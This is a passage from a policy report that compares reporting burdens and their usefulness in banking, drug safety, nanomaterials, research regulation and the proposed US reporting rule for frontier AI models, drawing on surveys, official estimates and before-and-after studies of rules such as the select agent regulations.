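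| Surveyed users of the data who found it valuable | 91% |

Users made almost all of the searches through agencies' own linked systems, and a search may return nothing useful. FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the value of its survey. The IRS figure is the most informative because it counts cases that might not otherwise have started. Suspicious activity reports accounted for 89% of those cases, which is about one in ten of all the investigations opened. The IRS opens roughly 3,000 criminal investigations a year, so about 300 began this way, out of millions of reports. This comparison understates the reports' usefulness, since other agencies also use them and many help with cases that are already open.

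In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that law enforcement had followed up with the banks on a median of 4% of their suspicious activity reports. Investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the share they use is probably higher, but banks seldom find out when this happens. According to MeriTalk's article on a GAO audit, law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether the reports were useful, so FinCEN has little feedback to pass on.

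The use of reports is easier to measure for a second kind, which firms must file on cash transactions above $10,000, suspicious or not. Firms filed about 167 million of these between 2014 and 2023, according to GAO's *Improvements Could Reduce Filer Burden* (2024). Investigators opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal in that period (RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024)). The $10,000 threshold has not changed since 1972, when it was worth more than $75,000 in today's money. Inflation has therefore extended the rule to more ordinary payments, and cheaper computing would likewise extend a fixed compute threshold to more ordinary AI projects.

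Some of the volume fits the "crying wolf" model, in which heavily fined banks report too much. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025, nearly all of it on TD Bank, which had failed to report a great deal of suspicious activity. Lower fines would not eliminate other useless reports, which banks file because the rules require them. Banks must file on every marijuana business they serve, even in states where the trade is legal, and about 80% of these reports flag nothing suspicious beyond the customer's line of work, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025).

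The 19 banks in the industry survey spent about $2.4 billion a year on all their work against money laundering and employed 14,000 people to do it. Smaller banks spend less in total, but compliance takes up a larger share of their operating expenses. GAO's *Opportunities Exist to Increase Law Enforcement Use of Bank Secrecy Act Reports* (2020) examined 11 banks and found that the share was about 2% at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest.

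The US government has started to discourage low-value reporting. In October 2025 FinCEN told banks that they need not file a suspicious activity report merely because a transaction is close to $10,000, and need not record their reasons each time they decide not to file. In April 2026 it proposed letting firms focus on higher-risk customers and activities. Treasury officials complained that regulators had too often measured success by the volume of policies, procedures and reports, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). The proposal covers firms' compliance programmes, but the consultancy K2 Integrity points out that it does not change the duty to file suspicious activity reports.

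### Medicine: a duty to pass on what others noticed

Clinical trials rarely include enough people to reveal a side effect that affects one patient in 50,000. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore collects reports of harm after a medicine goes on sale. Doctors and patients may report to the FDA or to the drug's manufacturer. The manufacturer must send the FDA any report of a serious reaction not mentioned on the drug's label within 15 days, and all other reports in periodic batches. Manufacturers supply well over 90% of the roughly two million reports the FDA receives each year.

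Drug manufacturers must report adverse reactions, but they get most of their information from people who have no duty to report. If a doctor doesn't connect a patient's illness with a drug, the manufacturer has nothing to pass on. A 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir pooled 37 studies from 12 countries and found that, in the median study, about 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. An AI company would likewise depend on outsiders to learn of harms to its users that it cannot observe.

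Even a very incomplete record can reveal a rare and distinctive harm. The cholesterol drug cerivastatin could cause severe muscle breakdown. By August 2001 the FDA had received reports of 31 American deaths from it, and the manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew the drug. Analysts had to divide the deaths by the number of prescriptions to see that the rate was more than ten times that of any similar drug.

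Reports work much less well when a drug causes a common illness. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks, but many people who took it were old enough to have heart attacks anyway, so their doctors had little reason to suspect the drug. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a clinical trial compared it with a placebo. By the same reasoning, incident reports could reveal an AI system that fails in a strange new way, but would be poor at detecting a small increase in something as common as fraud.

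A related duty falls directly on research. A company running a drug trial must quickly tell the FDA and every participating doctor about serious and unexpected reactions that the drug may have caused. The FDA's cancer office was receiving more than 17,000 of these reports a year. When Jonathan Jarow and colleagues at the FDA checked a random sample of 160 from 2015, they judged only 22 to be informative. Many of the events probably came from the cancer itself, since these patients are often gravely ill.

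The FDA had already tried to stop this defensive reporting with a rule it issued in 2010. The rule required companies to report single events only when there was evidence that the drug was responsible, and otherwise to look for patterns across the whole trial. Many companies kept reporting every event. Doctors at each hospital in the trial bear part of the burden, because they have to read and file every report.

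### Reports are not events

Reports to ASRS fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet and there were fewer flights to report on. When the numbers recovered in 2023, NASA called the rise a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. NASA may be right, because people who trust a system report more. But a rise could also mean more flights or more mistakes, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

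The share of events that people report also differs widely between systems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares nine industries, cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft in the United States reach the FAA's records. For side effects, the figure is about 6% in the median study in Hazell and Shakir's review. A bird strike is hard to mistake for anything else, and several people are likely to notice it, whereas many side effects look like ordinary illness.

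The number of reports also does not measure the amount of money involved. FinCEN studied reports from 2023 to 2025 that firms had linked to suspected human smuggling. Banks and similar institutions filed only about 3% of these reports, but theirs covered 61% of the money, or about $3 billion (summarised in Orrick, 2026).

These problems will affect comparisons between AI companies. If one developer reports 40 incidents in a year and another reports two, the first may be more dangerous, have more users, search harder for problems or define an incident more broadly.

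### Nanomaterials: asking nicely, then making it compulsory

Nanomaterials contain tiny particles, usually under 100 billionths of a metre across, which can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. By the mid-2000s companies were putting nanomaterials into sunscreens, paints and electronics, and hundreds of laboratories were developing new ones. Nobody knew which might harm people or wildlife. This resembled AI today more closely than aviation or banking does, because the risks were uncertain, the work was spread across firms and universities, and officials were unsure what existed.

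Britain was the first to try voluntary reporting on engineered nanomaterials. From September 2006 to September 2008, its environment ministry invited anyone who made, imported, used or researched these materials to send in what they knew about their properties, toxicity and likely exposure. The ministry asked only for data that people already had. It received about a dozen submissions, two from academics.

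The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a larger voluntary programme from January 2008 until the end of 2009. Companies could supply existing data under a basic scheme, or agree to develop new data with the agency under an in-depth scheme. By the end, 31 companies and trade associations had supplied information on 132 materials. In its interim review, the EPA estimated that about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market were missing from the basic scheme. Only four companies had agreed to the in-depth scheme, and the agency concluded that most firms were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily.

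Neither government offered companies much in return for reporting. A pilot who reports to NASA gains protection from a penalty, but a company that described its nanomaterials gained nothing it could use. It also risked exposing trade secrets or attracting regulation that competitors that did not report would avoid. Kolt and colleagues expect AI developers to hold back for similar reasons.

Since 2013, France has required anyone who produces, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a substance in nanoparticle form in a year to declare the quantity and intended uses by the following 1 May. The register received about 3,400 declarations in its first year and more than 10,000 in its second. Many distributors, especially sellers of farm chemicals, had only just realised that the duty applied to them, so the increase does not mean that the use of nanomaterials tripled.

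The first declarations covered about 500,000 tonnes, far more than the voluntary schemes had indicated. Much of it was carbon black, silica and other materials that industry had used for decades, because the legal definition depended on particle size, not novelty. When ANSES, the French agency that runs the register, reviewed it in 2020, it found that many declarations described the particles too poorly to help assess their risks. Although filing was compulsory, many filers did not have good measurements or did not send them.

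France requires a laboratory to declare a material only if it handles at least 100 grams of it in a year. Most academic groups fall below this threshold because they commonly work with milligrams or a few grams. Above it, researchers who do not put the material on the market can file a short declaration that gives little more than their identity and their field. This tells officials where larger-scale research is taking place without requiring scientists to describe a material that may change next month. Officials would not learn about a small batch of an unusually toxic material, however.

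The United States eventually introduced its own reporting requirement in 2017. Companies must report once on each nanomaterial they make or process, and for most new ones they must do so at least 135 days before manufacturing begins. Small companies are exempt, as is anyone who handles only small quantities solely for research and development.

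## Surveys and official estimates of the hours that compliance takes

None of these registers records how long a declaration takes to prepare. The evidence comes from surveys in which scientists estimate how they spent their time, and from forecasts that agencies publish before a rule takes effect. The best-known figure, which critics of regulation often quote, is that American scientists spend more than 40% of their federally funded research time on administration. But much of that time goes to applying for and managing grants.

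### Three surveys of American scientists

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of ten US federal agencies and more than 200 universities and research institutes, tries to reduce grant paperwork. It has run three surveys of the scientists who lead federally funded projects.

| Year | Scientists invited | Replies | Response rate | Research time spent on requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
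| 2005 | 23,325 | 6,081 | 26% | 42% |
| 2012 | 53,428 | 13,453 | 25% | 42% |
| 2018 | 56,869 | 11,167 | 20% | 44% |

*The FDP Faculty Burden Survey* (Rockwell, 2009) describes the 2005 round, and *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) describes the next one. The 2018 participation figures are preliminary and come from a faculty representative's notes, *FDP Meeting* (University of Miami, 2018). *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025) converts the 2018 result to about 12 hours a week and lists no later round.

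In 2012 the Partnership asked scientists to divide the time they spent on federally funded research among five activities:

| Activity | Average share |
|---|---|
| Active research, from reading and experiments to publishing | 57.7% |
| Writing proposals and preparing budgets | 15.4% |
| Other work before the grant, such as getting approvals and writing security plans | 5.7% |
| Running the grant, including purchases, staff and compliance with regulations | 13.6% |
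| Writing progress and final reports | 7.6% |

Proposals and reports to funders account for more than half of the 42%. Safety rules can account for only part of the other 19 percentage points, which also include hiring people and buying equipment. Some of this work also helps the research. Schneider and colleagues accept that writing a proposal can improve a project, but they count the time because scientists have to write proposals to get funding.

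The two 42% figures may not measure the same thing. According to Rockwell, the 2005 survey excluded applications for new grants. The 2012 figure would be about 32% without proposals. Either the share of time spent on other administrative work fell considerably in seven years, or many scientists in 2005 counted their applications anyway. The second seems more likely, since the 2005 survey had a category for "pre-award activities" that included preparing budgets.

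### How much of it is safety?

The 2012 survey also asked about 23 specific duties, of which the average scientist had between eight and nine. Scientists rated how much research time each duty took, and Schneider and colleagues called the loss substantial if the answer was "some", "quite a bit" or "very much", which is a fairly low threshold.

| Duty | Substantial loss, among scientists who had the duty | Substantial loss, among all respondents |
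|---|---|---|
| Managing a grant's finances | About 67% | 59% |
| Hiring and managing staff | About 67% | 56% |
| Research on human subjects | About 70% | 30% |
| General laboratory safety | 44% | 23% |
| Research on animals | Almost 80% | 20% |
| Recombinant DNA | 37% | 8% |
| Export controls | 37% | 5% |
| Select agents (listed dangerous pathogens and toxins) | 43% | 3% |

*Results of the 2012 Faculty Workload Survey (FWS)* (Schneider, 2013) gives the number of scientists reporting a substantial loss of time for several of these duties, and the last column uses those numbers. Animal and human research rules take the most time from the scientists they apply to, but accounting and staff management affect far more people.

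A more useful comparison for AI is between scientists with many duties and scientists with few. Schneider and colleagues sorted respondents by the kinds of duty they had:

| Duties | Share of respondents | Time taken from research |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively few | 6% | 31% |
| Finances, staff and records of working time | 27% | 40% |
| These plus one specialised area, such as human subjects or animals and laboratory safety | 42% | 43% |
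| Two or more specialised areas, or any national security duties | 25% | About 46% |

An additional specialised area is associated with a further loss of about three percentage points. Masucci's 12 hours imply that a typical respondent spends about 27 hours a week on federal research, so three points are roughly 50 minutes a week. This is only a rough guide to how much time a new safety regime would take, because a scientist who runs clinical trials differs from a mathematician in many ways besides paperwork. But it is probably a better guide than the 42%, since scientists with few of these duties still lost 31%.

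Scientists in 2012 thought that good administrative help would give them back a little over a quarter of the time they spent on requirements. In the 1990s the Partnership asked more than 2,500 scientists about a change that had given universities more freedom in managing grants. They reported putting 90% of the time they saved into scholarly work, and 73% of that, or about two-thirds of all the time saved, into research itself.

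### Who answered, and what they remembered

At most about a quarter of the invited scientists took part in any round. Scientists who resent paperwork may have been more likely to answer, although those with the most paperwork may have been too busy. Nonresponse could have a large effect on the estimates. If the four-fifths who did not answer the 2018 survey spent 30% of their research time on administration, the average for all invited scientists would be about 33%.

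In 2012 the Partnership sent letters as well as emails to 5,000 randomly chosen scientists, to see whether the method of invitation affected the results. This test couldn't show how people who ignored both would have answered. The surveys also left out scientists who had no federal grant, including any who had given up applying because of the paperwork. They covered only project leaders, so they missed the hours that students, technicians and university administrators spent complying with the same rules.

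The estimates also depend on memory. The 2012 respondents were describing an academic year that had ended at least about seven months earlier, and few people record how they divide their time. Respondents' sense that the burden was growing doesn't fit their estimates very well either. In 2005, 84% said that it had grown in recent years, and in 2012 most said it had grown over the previous five or six years. Schneider and colleagues had expected to find an increase, but the average estimate was the same in 2012 as in 2005.

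These problems make the exact percentage unreliable. They affect the ranking of tasks less, since a scientist who exaggerates the time spent on everything will still tend to rank the most time-consuming tasks highest. The ranking was also fairly similar in 2005 and 2012.

### Scientists who work with dangerous pathogens

About 6% of the 2012 respondents worked under the select agent rules, and fewer than half of those said the rules took a substantial amount of research time. Of 6,105 written comments about frustrating duties, only 16 were about select agents, 19 about recombinant DNA and 58 about biosafety, compared with more than 1,300 about finances. The first three counts are low partly because few respondents had those duties.

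In their comments, scientists complained that the select agent rules kept changing, were inconsistent, and cost money that nobody reimbursed. Most agreed that biosafety regulation was critical but objected that universities and agencies treated strains known to be safe like potentially dangerous ones. About three decades after NIH exempted most experiments with *E. coli* K-12, some said they still had to register recombinant DNA work that had gone on for years without any sign of a hazard. They asked for longer lists of exempt strains. The biosafety officers at Gillum and colleagues' workshop instead complained of vague wording.

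Scientists who work with select agents usually have to follow more than one set of rules. Schneider's slides describe 1,288 respondents with national security duties, more than half of whom worked under the select agent rules. About 95% of the 1,288 also had duties related to general laboratory safety, 83% to biosafety, 68% to animal research and 64% to recombinant DNA. An agency's estimate of the hours its own form takes does not include the time spent on these other duties.

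Surveys of working scientists also miss those who left the field. Other researchers have looked for such departures in published work on anthrax and Ebola.

### Overlapping rules, and 53 ways to simplify them

Rockwell describes the burden as "the death of a thousand cuts", which a government could not solve by repealing any single rule. *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), by a National Academies committee that advises the US government, similarly attributes the burden to requirements that overlap or conflict. For instance, the Department of Agriculture and the Public Health Service each have rules on animal research, and a single experiment may have to satisfy both.

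Universities also add rules of their own. They often interpret federal requirements as strictly as possible because they fear audits, and some small and medium-sized universities avoid research that carries even a slight risk of non-compliance. In the 2012 survey, scientists complained of having to account in detail for their working time and purchases when no federal agency had asked for this. This resembles the defensive reporting of heavily fined banks, except that most of the extra paperwork never reaches the government.

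The National Academies also cite cost estimates from the Council on Governmental Relations, an association of research universities, which wants fewer rules. They are averages per institution for one year:

| Requirement | Universities with more than $100 million a year in federal research money | Smaller institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing foreign ties and other research security information | $444,008 | $100,202 |
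| NIH's policy on managing and sharing data | Nearly $1.4 million | Just over $1 million |

The cost of complying with the data policy is largely fixed, so smaller institutions would spend a larger share of their federal research money on it. A university with $500 million in such funding would spend about 0.3% of it on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 2%. The association collected these figures in 2022, before the policy took effect, so they are forecasts by the people who would have to comply.

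Of the research rules that the federal government has adopted or substantially changed since 1991, 62% date from 2014 to 2024. But the number of rules is a poor measure of the hours that compliance takes. The Partnership's estimate rose by only two percentage points between 2012 and 2018. Many of the newer rules, including those on research security, came after the last survey, so nobody has measured their effect on scientists' time in the same way.

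The committee's three principles were that agencies should harmonise their requirements, match them to the risk of the project, and use technology to simplify compliance. It then offered 53 options in seven areas, with arguments for and against each. One would let scientists apply for grants in two stages, sending a short proposal first and the full paperwork only if the proposal did well. Others would make federal rules on animal research, or on human subjects, more consistent.

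Matching rules to risk is the principle most relevant to AI, because using the same form for every project wastes the most time on the least dangerous ones. Better technology may help less than it seems, since Rockwell found that online systems had often added to scientists' work by requiring the lead scientist to log in and enter routine information that an assistant used to handle.

Universities welcomed the report. Licitra wrote in *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research* that reducing this burden was a top priority for the Association of American Universities, which published the piece, and noted that the Trump administration had ordered agencies to repeal ten rules for every new one. Change since then has been piecemeal. In January 2026 NIH adopted the common forms that the National Science Foundation already used for reporting scientists' CVs and other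 funding. A biosafety policy that NIH has drafted but not finalized would apply lighter review to low-risk experiments. An August 2025 executive order told agencies to write their calls for proposals in plain language, and also added a review of grants by political appointees.

An earlier National Academies report, published in 2016, made 40 recommendations. Agencies adopted a few, such as letting a single ethics board review a study that takes place at several institutions. Congress also told the White House budget office to set up a board to coordinate research rules, as the report had proposed, but the office never did.

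### 5,000 hours for fifteen companies

The most detailed official forecast of the hours AI reporting would take comes from a US rule that never took effect. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to make companies report on powerful AI models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. In January 2024 BIS, the part of the department that also collects nuclear research reports, sent a compulsory survey to the companies it knew to be building or planning such models. In September it proposed requiring regular reports (Federal Register, 2024).

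Two things would have triggered the duty:

- A training run of more than 10²⁶ operations.
- A computing cluster with a theoretical speed of more than 10²⁰ operations a second and very fast connections between its machines.

A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would take about 12 days to complete a training run at the other threshold. The cluster would need about 320,000 of the A100 chips in Heim and Koessler's example.

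The process had several steps:

1. Every quarter, a company told BIS by email about any such training run or cluster, including those it planned for the next six months.
2. BIS sent questions. They had to cover training plans, security, who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.
3. The company had 30 days to answer.
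4. If the answers were incomplete, it had 14 days to correct them.
5. If BIS wanted something clarified, the company had seven days, though it could ask for more.

Under the proposal, a company that no longer had anything to report would still have to confirm this by email for seven quarters. BIS would keep the answers confidential. Companies would have to notify BIS but would not need a license, so they could begin training while still answering questions.

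The proposal defined "company" as any organised group of people, potentially including universities and research centres. The duty applied even more widely, to any organisation or individual in the United States. Only the thresholds kept academics out. BIS thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded them, all well-resourced technology firms.

It estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, this is 333 hours each, or roughly a sixth of one employee's working year, which comes to about 83 hours a quarter. With only five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each, or half an employee's working year. At $200 an hour, the reports would cost the industry $1 million a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of one leading model.

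BIS gave no breakdown of the 5,000 hours, and it had yet to write the questions that companies would have to answer. If it had measured how long companies spent on the January survey, the proposal did not say so. The figure also leaves several things out:

- Models trained mainly on biological data, for which BIS planned a separate survey. Because of the order's lower threshold, these are the models that a university would be most likely to have to report.
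- Any extra testing or security that a company might do because it expected the government to ask about it.
- The risk that secrets would leak. BIS called the information extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to store it.
- The government's own time in reading the answers.

The estimate also treats all hours alike, although a technical question with a seven-day deadline could take researchers away from the next training run.

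Scientists' experience with quarterly reports suggests that the frequency of reporting affects how burdensome it is. About a quarter of the respondents to the Partnership's 2012 survey had duties linked to grants from the 2009 economic stimulus, which required quarterly reports. Of these respondents, 44% said the duties took substantial time from research, and many complained that the reports were too frequent, repetitive or detailed. BIS proposed to reduce this problem by letting companies with nothing new to report say so.

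The main legal objection, made by Republican state attorneys general and members of Congress, was that the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, did not give the president power to supervise AI development in peacetime. BIS had already argued in its proposal that the armed forces would depend on these models and that officials needed to know how many existed and how safe they were. It invited objections to the quarterly schedule, the thresholds and the storage of data. It also promised to update the thresholds as the technology advanced, which might limit how many more organisations had to report.

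President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and three days later told agencies to review what they had done under it. BIS never issued a final rule, so nobody could compare its estimate of 5,000 hours with the time companies spent.

### What Europe and the states expected

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the supplier of a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, such as software that screens job applicants, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements. Checking compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission had an interest in showing that its proposal was affordable. It based these figures on a study by two consultancies and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank.

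The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used the same study to estimate a total cost of €31 billion over five years. It calculated that a small firm with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. CEPS objected that the Center had applied the costs too widely and ignored precautions many companies already took.

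Much of the gap comes from quality management, the procedures a company uses to check its own work. The study estimated that setting up such a system from scratch costs €193,000 to €330,000. Medical device makers already have one, but a start-up may not. The two sides were therefore estimating the burden on different kinds of firms, and a single average would not describe either kind well.

None of these figures covers the duties of frontier developers. European lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, after the Commission had made its estimates.

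American states have produced fewer estimates. California's legislature examined SB 53 mainly for its cost to the state, not for the hours developers would spend complying. The state's privacy regulator estimated that a separate set of draft rules, on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits, would cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year. In 2025 it cut that estimate by about two-thirds after narrowing the rules. Most of these costs were unrelated to frontier AI, but the size of the cut shows how much an estimate depends on who has to comply.

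### Forecasts compared with experience

For a few older requirements, there is both an official estimate of the hours they take and a figure from the people who do the work. The National Science Foundation tells applicants that a grant proposal takes about 120 hours on average. In a study published in 2015, Ted and Courtney von Hippel surveyed astronomers and psychologists and found that lead scientists spent an average of 116 hours on a proposal and their co-investigators another 55. The official figure is close to the lead scientists' average but about 30% below the team's total of 171 hours.

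The gap between official and industry estimates is much larger in banking. FinCEN has estimated that a suspicious activity report takes about two hours, while large banks surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute said about 21. Banks have a reason to give a high number, but the two estimates also cover different work. FinCEN mainly counted the time to prepare and file the report, whereas a bank must first investigate the customer to decide whether to file one.

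Some burdens also shrink as people get used to a rule. Between 2005 and 2012, scientists' ratings of the time they lost to medical privacy rules fell slightly. Schneider and colleagues suggest this was because the rules were still fairly new in 2005 and universities had since fixed early problems with software and procedures. A survey in the first year of an AI law could overstate its long-run burden.

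The Commerce Department's forecast could have been as far off as the one for banks. Ten times the forecast hours would be 3,333 a year for each of 15 companies, the work of fewer than two full-time employees.

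## What changed after reporting rules were introduced

To find out whether scientists discovered less because of a reporting rule, researchers compare a field before and after the rule, preferably alongside a similar field that the rule did not cover. Even an exact count of the hours spent complying would not show this.

### How the United States came to register its anthrax laboratories

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post. He used a false letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory. Private citizens could legally own the bacteria, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress responded in 1996 with a law that led to a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents. From April 1997, laboratories had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and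 Prevention (CDC) before sending or receiving them.

Under the 1996 framework, a laboratory that kept samples without shipping or receiving them did not have to register. In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores, which infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories had anthrax, but the CDC's list covered only those that had shipped or received it since 1997, according to *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015). Morse, a CDC scientist, had co-chaired the committee that designed the framework.

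The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred some people from handling select agents, including anyone convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison. It also set a prison term of up to ten years for possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose. A second law, in 2002, led to rules with these main duties:

- A laboratory must register if it possesses, uses or transfers a select agent.
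- It must submit names and fingerprints for everyone who needs access, and they may not work unescorted until the government has cleared them.
- It must secure its samples and keep an inventory of them.
- It must get approval for each transfer.
- It must report any theft, loss or release, and admit inspectors.

These rules are therefore partly a licensing system. Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that officials expected them to affect more than 1,500 institutions and to cost each one between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year. At the end of 2012, only a little over 400 facilities were registered. Officials may have overestimated how many institutions had the agents, or some institutions may have got rid of their samples to avoid registering.

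### From 17 papers per million dollars to three

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT act and the 2002 bioterrorism preparedness act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) measured, before and after the new laws, the number of American papers on anthrax and Ebola per dollar of research funding awarded. It used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent, for comparison.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
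|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so the select agent rules can't explain the whole rise in cost for anthrax and Ebola. Dividing their increases by the *Klebsiella* increase leaves a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

By other measures the field was thriving. More papers appeared each year, more scientists wrote them and more institutions worked together. Research also spread out, although Dias and colleagues had expected it to concentrate in a few well-guarded centres. Work with foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, which is odd because the rules should have affected that work least.

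Authors also left the field faster than *Klebsiella* researchers left theirs. Some may have quit because of the rules, as a few prominent scientists publicly did. Morse suggests that others were graduate students who changed subjects after finishing their degrees.

The main rival explanation for the fall in papers per dollar is the growth in funding. Congress raised bioterrorism research funding at one NIH institute from $270 million in 2002 to at least $1.5 billion in 2003, according to The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research*. Suppose a field publishes 170 papers a year on $10 million, or 17 per million dollars. Its budget then grows to $60 million, but the new money goes to equipment, vaccine development and training newcomers, so it still publishes 170 papers. The rate falls to 2.8 per million without any new rule.

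That example is extreme, since the number of papers actually rose, and the anthrax budget may not have grown by the same multiple as the institute's. But a comparison with *Klebsiella* cannot rule the explanation out, because the bioterrorism money was not meant for *Klebsiella*. A better comparison would be a pathogen that received the new money but stayed off the list.

The same laws applied to anthrax and Ebola, but the extra rise in cost was much larger for anthrax. This suggests that funding also mattered, since anthrax was the organism in the letters and so probably a higher priority for new spending. Alternatively, the rules may have changed less for Ebola laboratories because they already had strict security.

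Interviews suggest that the rules probably raised costs. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said that some researchers thought paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that research money was being spent on guards, cameras and walls (Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*). If a typical paper took twice as long and cost twice as much, that would more than explain the extra rise for Ebola but leave nearly another doubling unexplained for anthrax. Morse points out that laboratory animals and high-containment experiments had also become more expensive, and that the study did not account for possible changes in the kind of research being done.

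The fivefold figure that critics sometimes quote is therefore too high an estimate of the rules' effect. A doubling is plausible, but these data are not enough to confirm it.

### Who waited and who left

Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, told Grant that in 1998 it took her about a month to get into the highest-security laboratory. By 2010, newcomers waited six to nine months before they could start training in the laboratory one level below. The Army adds its own requirements to the federal ones, so civilian scientists may have waited less.

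Other duties took time without obviously making anyone safer, and Casman said that "making the paperwork less absurd would really help." Scientists had to record exact volumes even when they moved a few drops between containers in the same room. But someone who wanted to misuse the bacteria would need only a tiny amount, because bacteria multiply.

In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had used research funds for security upgrades. Few wanted to abolish the rules, though. In a later survey, 93% agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and respondents rated the background check as the most effective part of the rules. Many also worried that accidentally breaking a rule would damage their careers (Morse summarises both surveys).

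The rules also seem to have led some laboratories to stop working with the listed agents. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues interviewed researchers, safety staff and companies. They heard that many laboratories had let their registration lapse after the government revised the rules in 2005, and that more gave it up after another revision in 2012. The 2012 revision was partly a response to complaints that the same controls applied to every listed agent, however dangerous. It addressed these complaints largely by adding requirements for the most dangerous agents, such as a third physical barrier and continuing checks on employees' behaviour. Checking one person for this work could cost more than $2,000.

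Laboratories that stayed registered often let fewer people work with the agents. Several ended or cut back their visiting scientist programmes, and some stopped hiring foreigners, whose clearance takes longest. One large veterinary laboratory chose not to register, partly because it often employed the spouses of foreign students as technicians. Drug companies could avoid the rules by paying contract laboratories to do the experiments. The contractors passed their security costs on to the government, which funds most of this work, so the same budget bought less research.

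Berger and colleagues spoke to too few people to say how common any of this was, and they note that most earlier studies could not separate the effects of the rules from those of changes in funding. Their account is compatible with the growing network that Dias and colleagues found, because new grants could have attracted laboratories faster than the rules drove others away, and the 2012 departures came after the Dias study.

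Some of the research that suffered had little to do with terrorism. John Galgiani, a microbiologist in Arizona, studied valley fever, a lung disease caused by a soil fungus. Hospital and commercial laboratories used to send him samples from patients, but after the fungus became a select agent, they destroyed the samples instead (The Scientist's *Select Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research*). By 2015, the fungus was no longer on the select agent list.

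The security benefits are even harder to measure. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of possible losses or releases and none of theft. Investigators confirmed one loss in 3,412 shipments, and the FBI concluded that a shipping facility had destroyed the package. But no comparable records exist from before the rules, so nobody can say whether thefts fell. The FBI eventually identified the sender of the anthrax letters as Bruce Ivins, who had worked at the Army's laboratory for decades. A complete register might have led investigators to the laboratory sooner, but a criminal records check would probably not have stopped him from working there.

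### A stricter safety regime without a funding surge

In December 2008 Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, spilled a chemical that catches fire in air. She died of her burns. Prosecutors brought the first criminal case against an American professor over laboratory safety, and the University of California system introduced more inspections and training and stricter protocols for dangerous chemicals.

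*Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023) followed 592 of the university's chemistry laboratories from 2004 to 2017. The study compared "wet" laboratories, where people handle chemicals, with "dry" ones, which do only theory and computing. The two groups had followed similar trends before the accident. Afterwards, the wet laboratories published about 3% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison with dry laboratories, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

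This is a cleaner comparison than the one for anthrax, because both groups belonged to the same university and neither alone received a sudden, large increase in funding. Its weakness is that computational chemistry may have changed for unrelated reasons after 2008. If dry laboratories had begun to publish less, for instance, the comparison would understate any drop in publishing that the rules caused in wet laboratories.

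The rules may have affected what chemists studied more than how much they published. Laboratories that had often used dangerous compounds began using fewer flammable ones and fewer hazardous ones that were new to them. This could be the safer behaviour the university wanted, but it could also be a chilling effect if some of the avoided compounds would have produced interesting results.

Results from industry are also mixed. Galasso and colleagues cite one study in which mines became 11% less productive when safety measures increased after disasters, and another in which more rigorous workplace inspections had no significant effect on firms' productivity.

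### Inventions that only the government could read

Inventors who apply for a patent report to the government how their invention works, and the patent's publication normally makes that knowledge public. During the Second World War, the US patent office prevented this by issuing secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications, in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. It stopped examining these applications and forbade the inventors to disclose their work or apply abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders at once at the end of the war.

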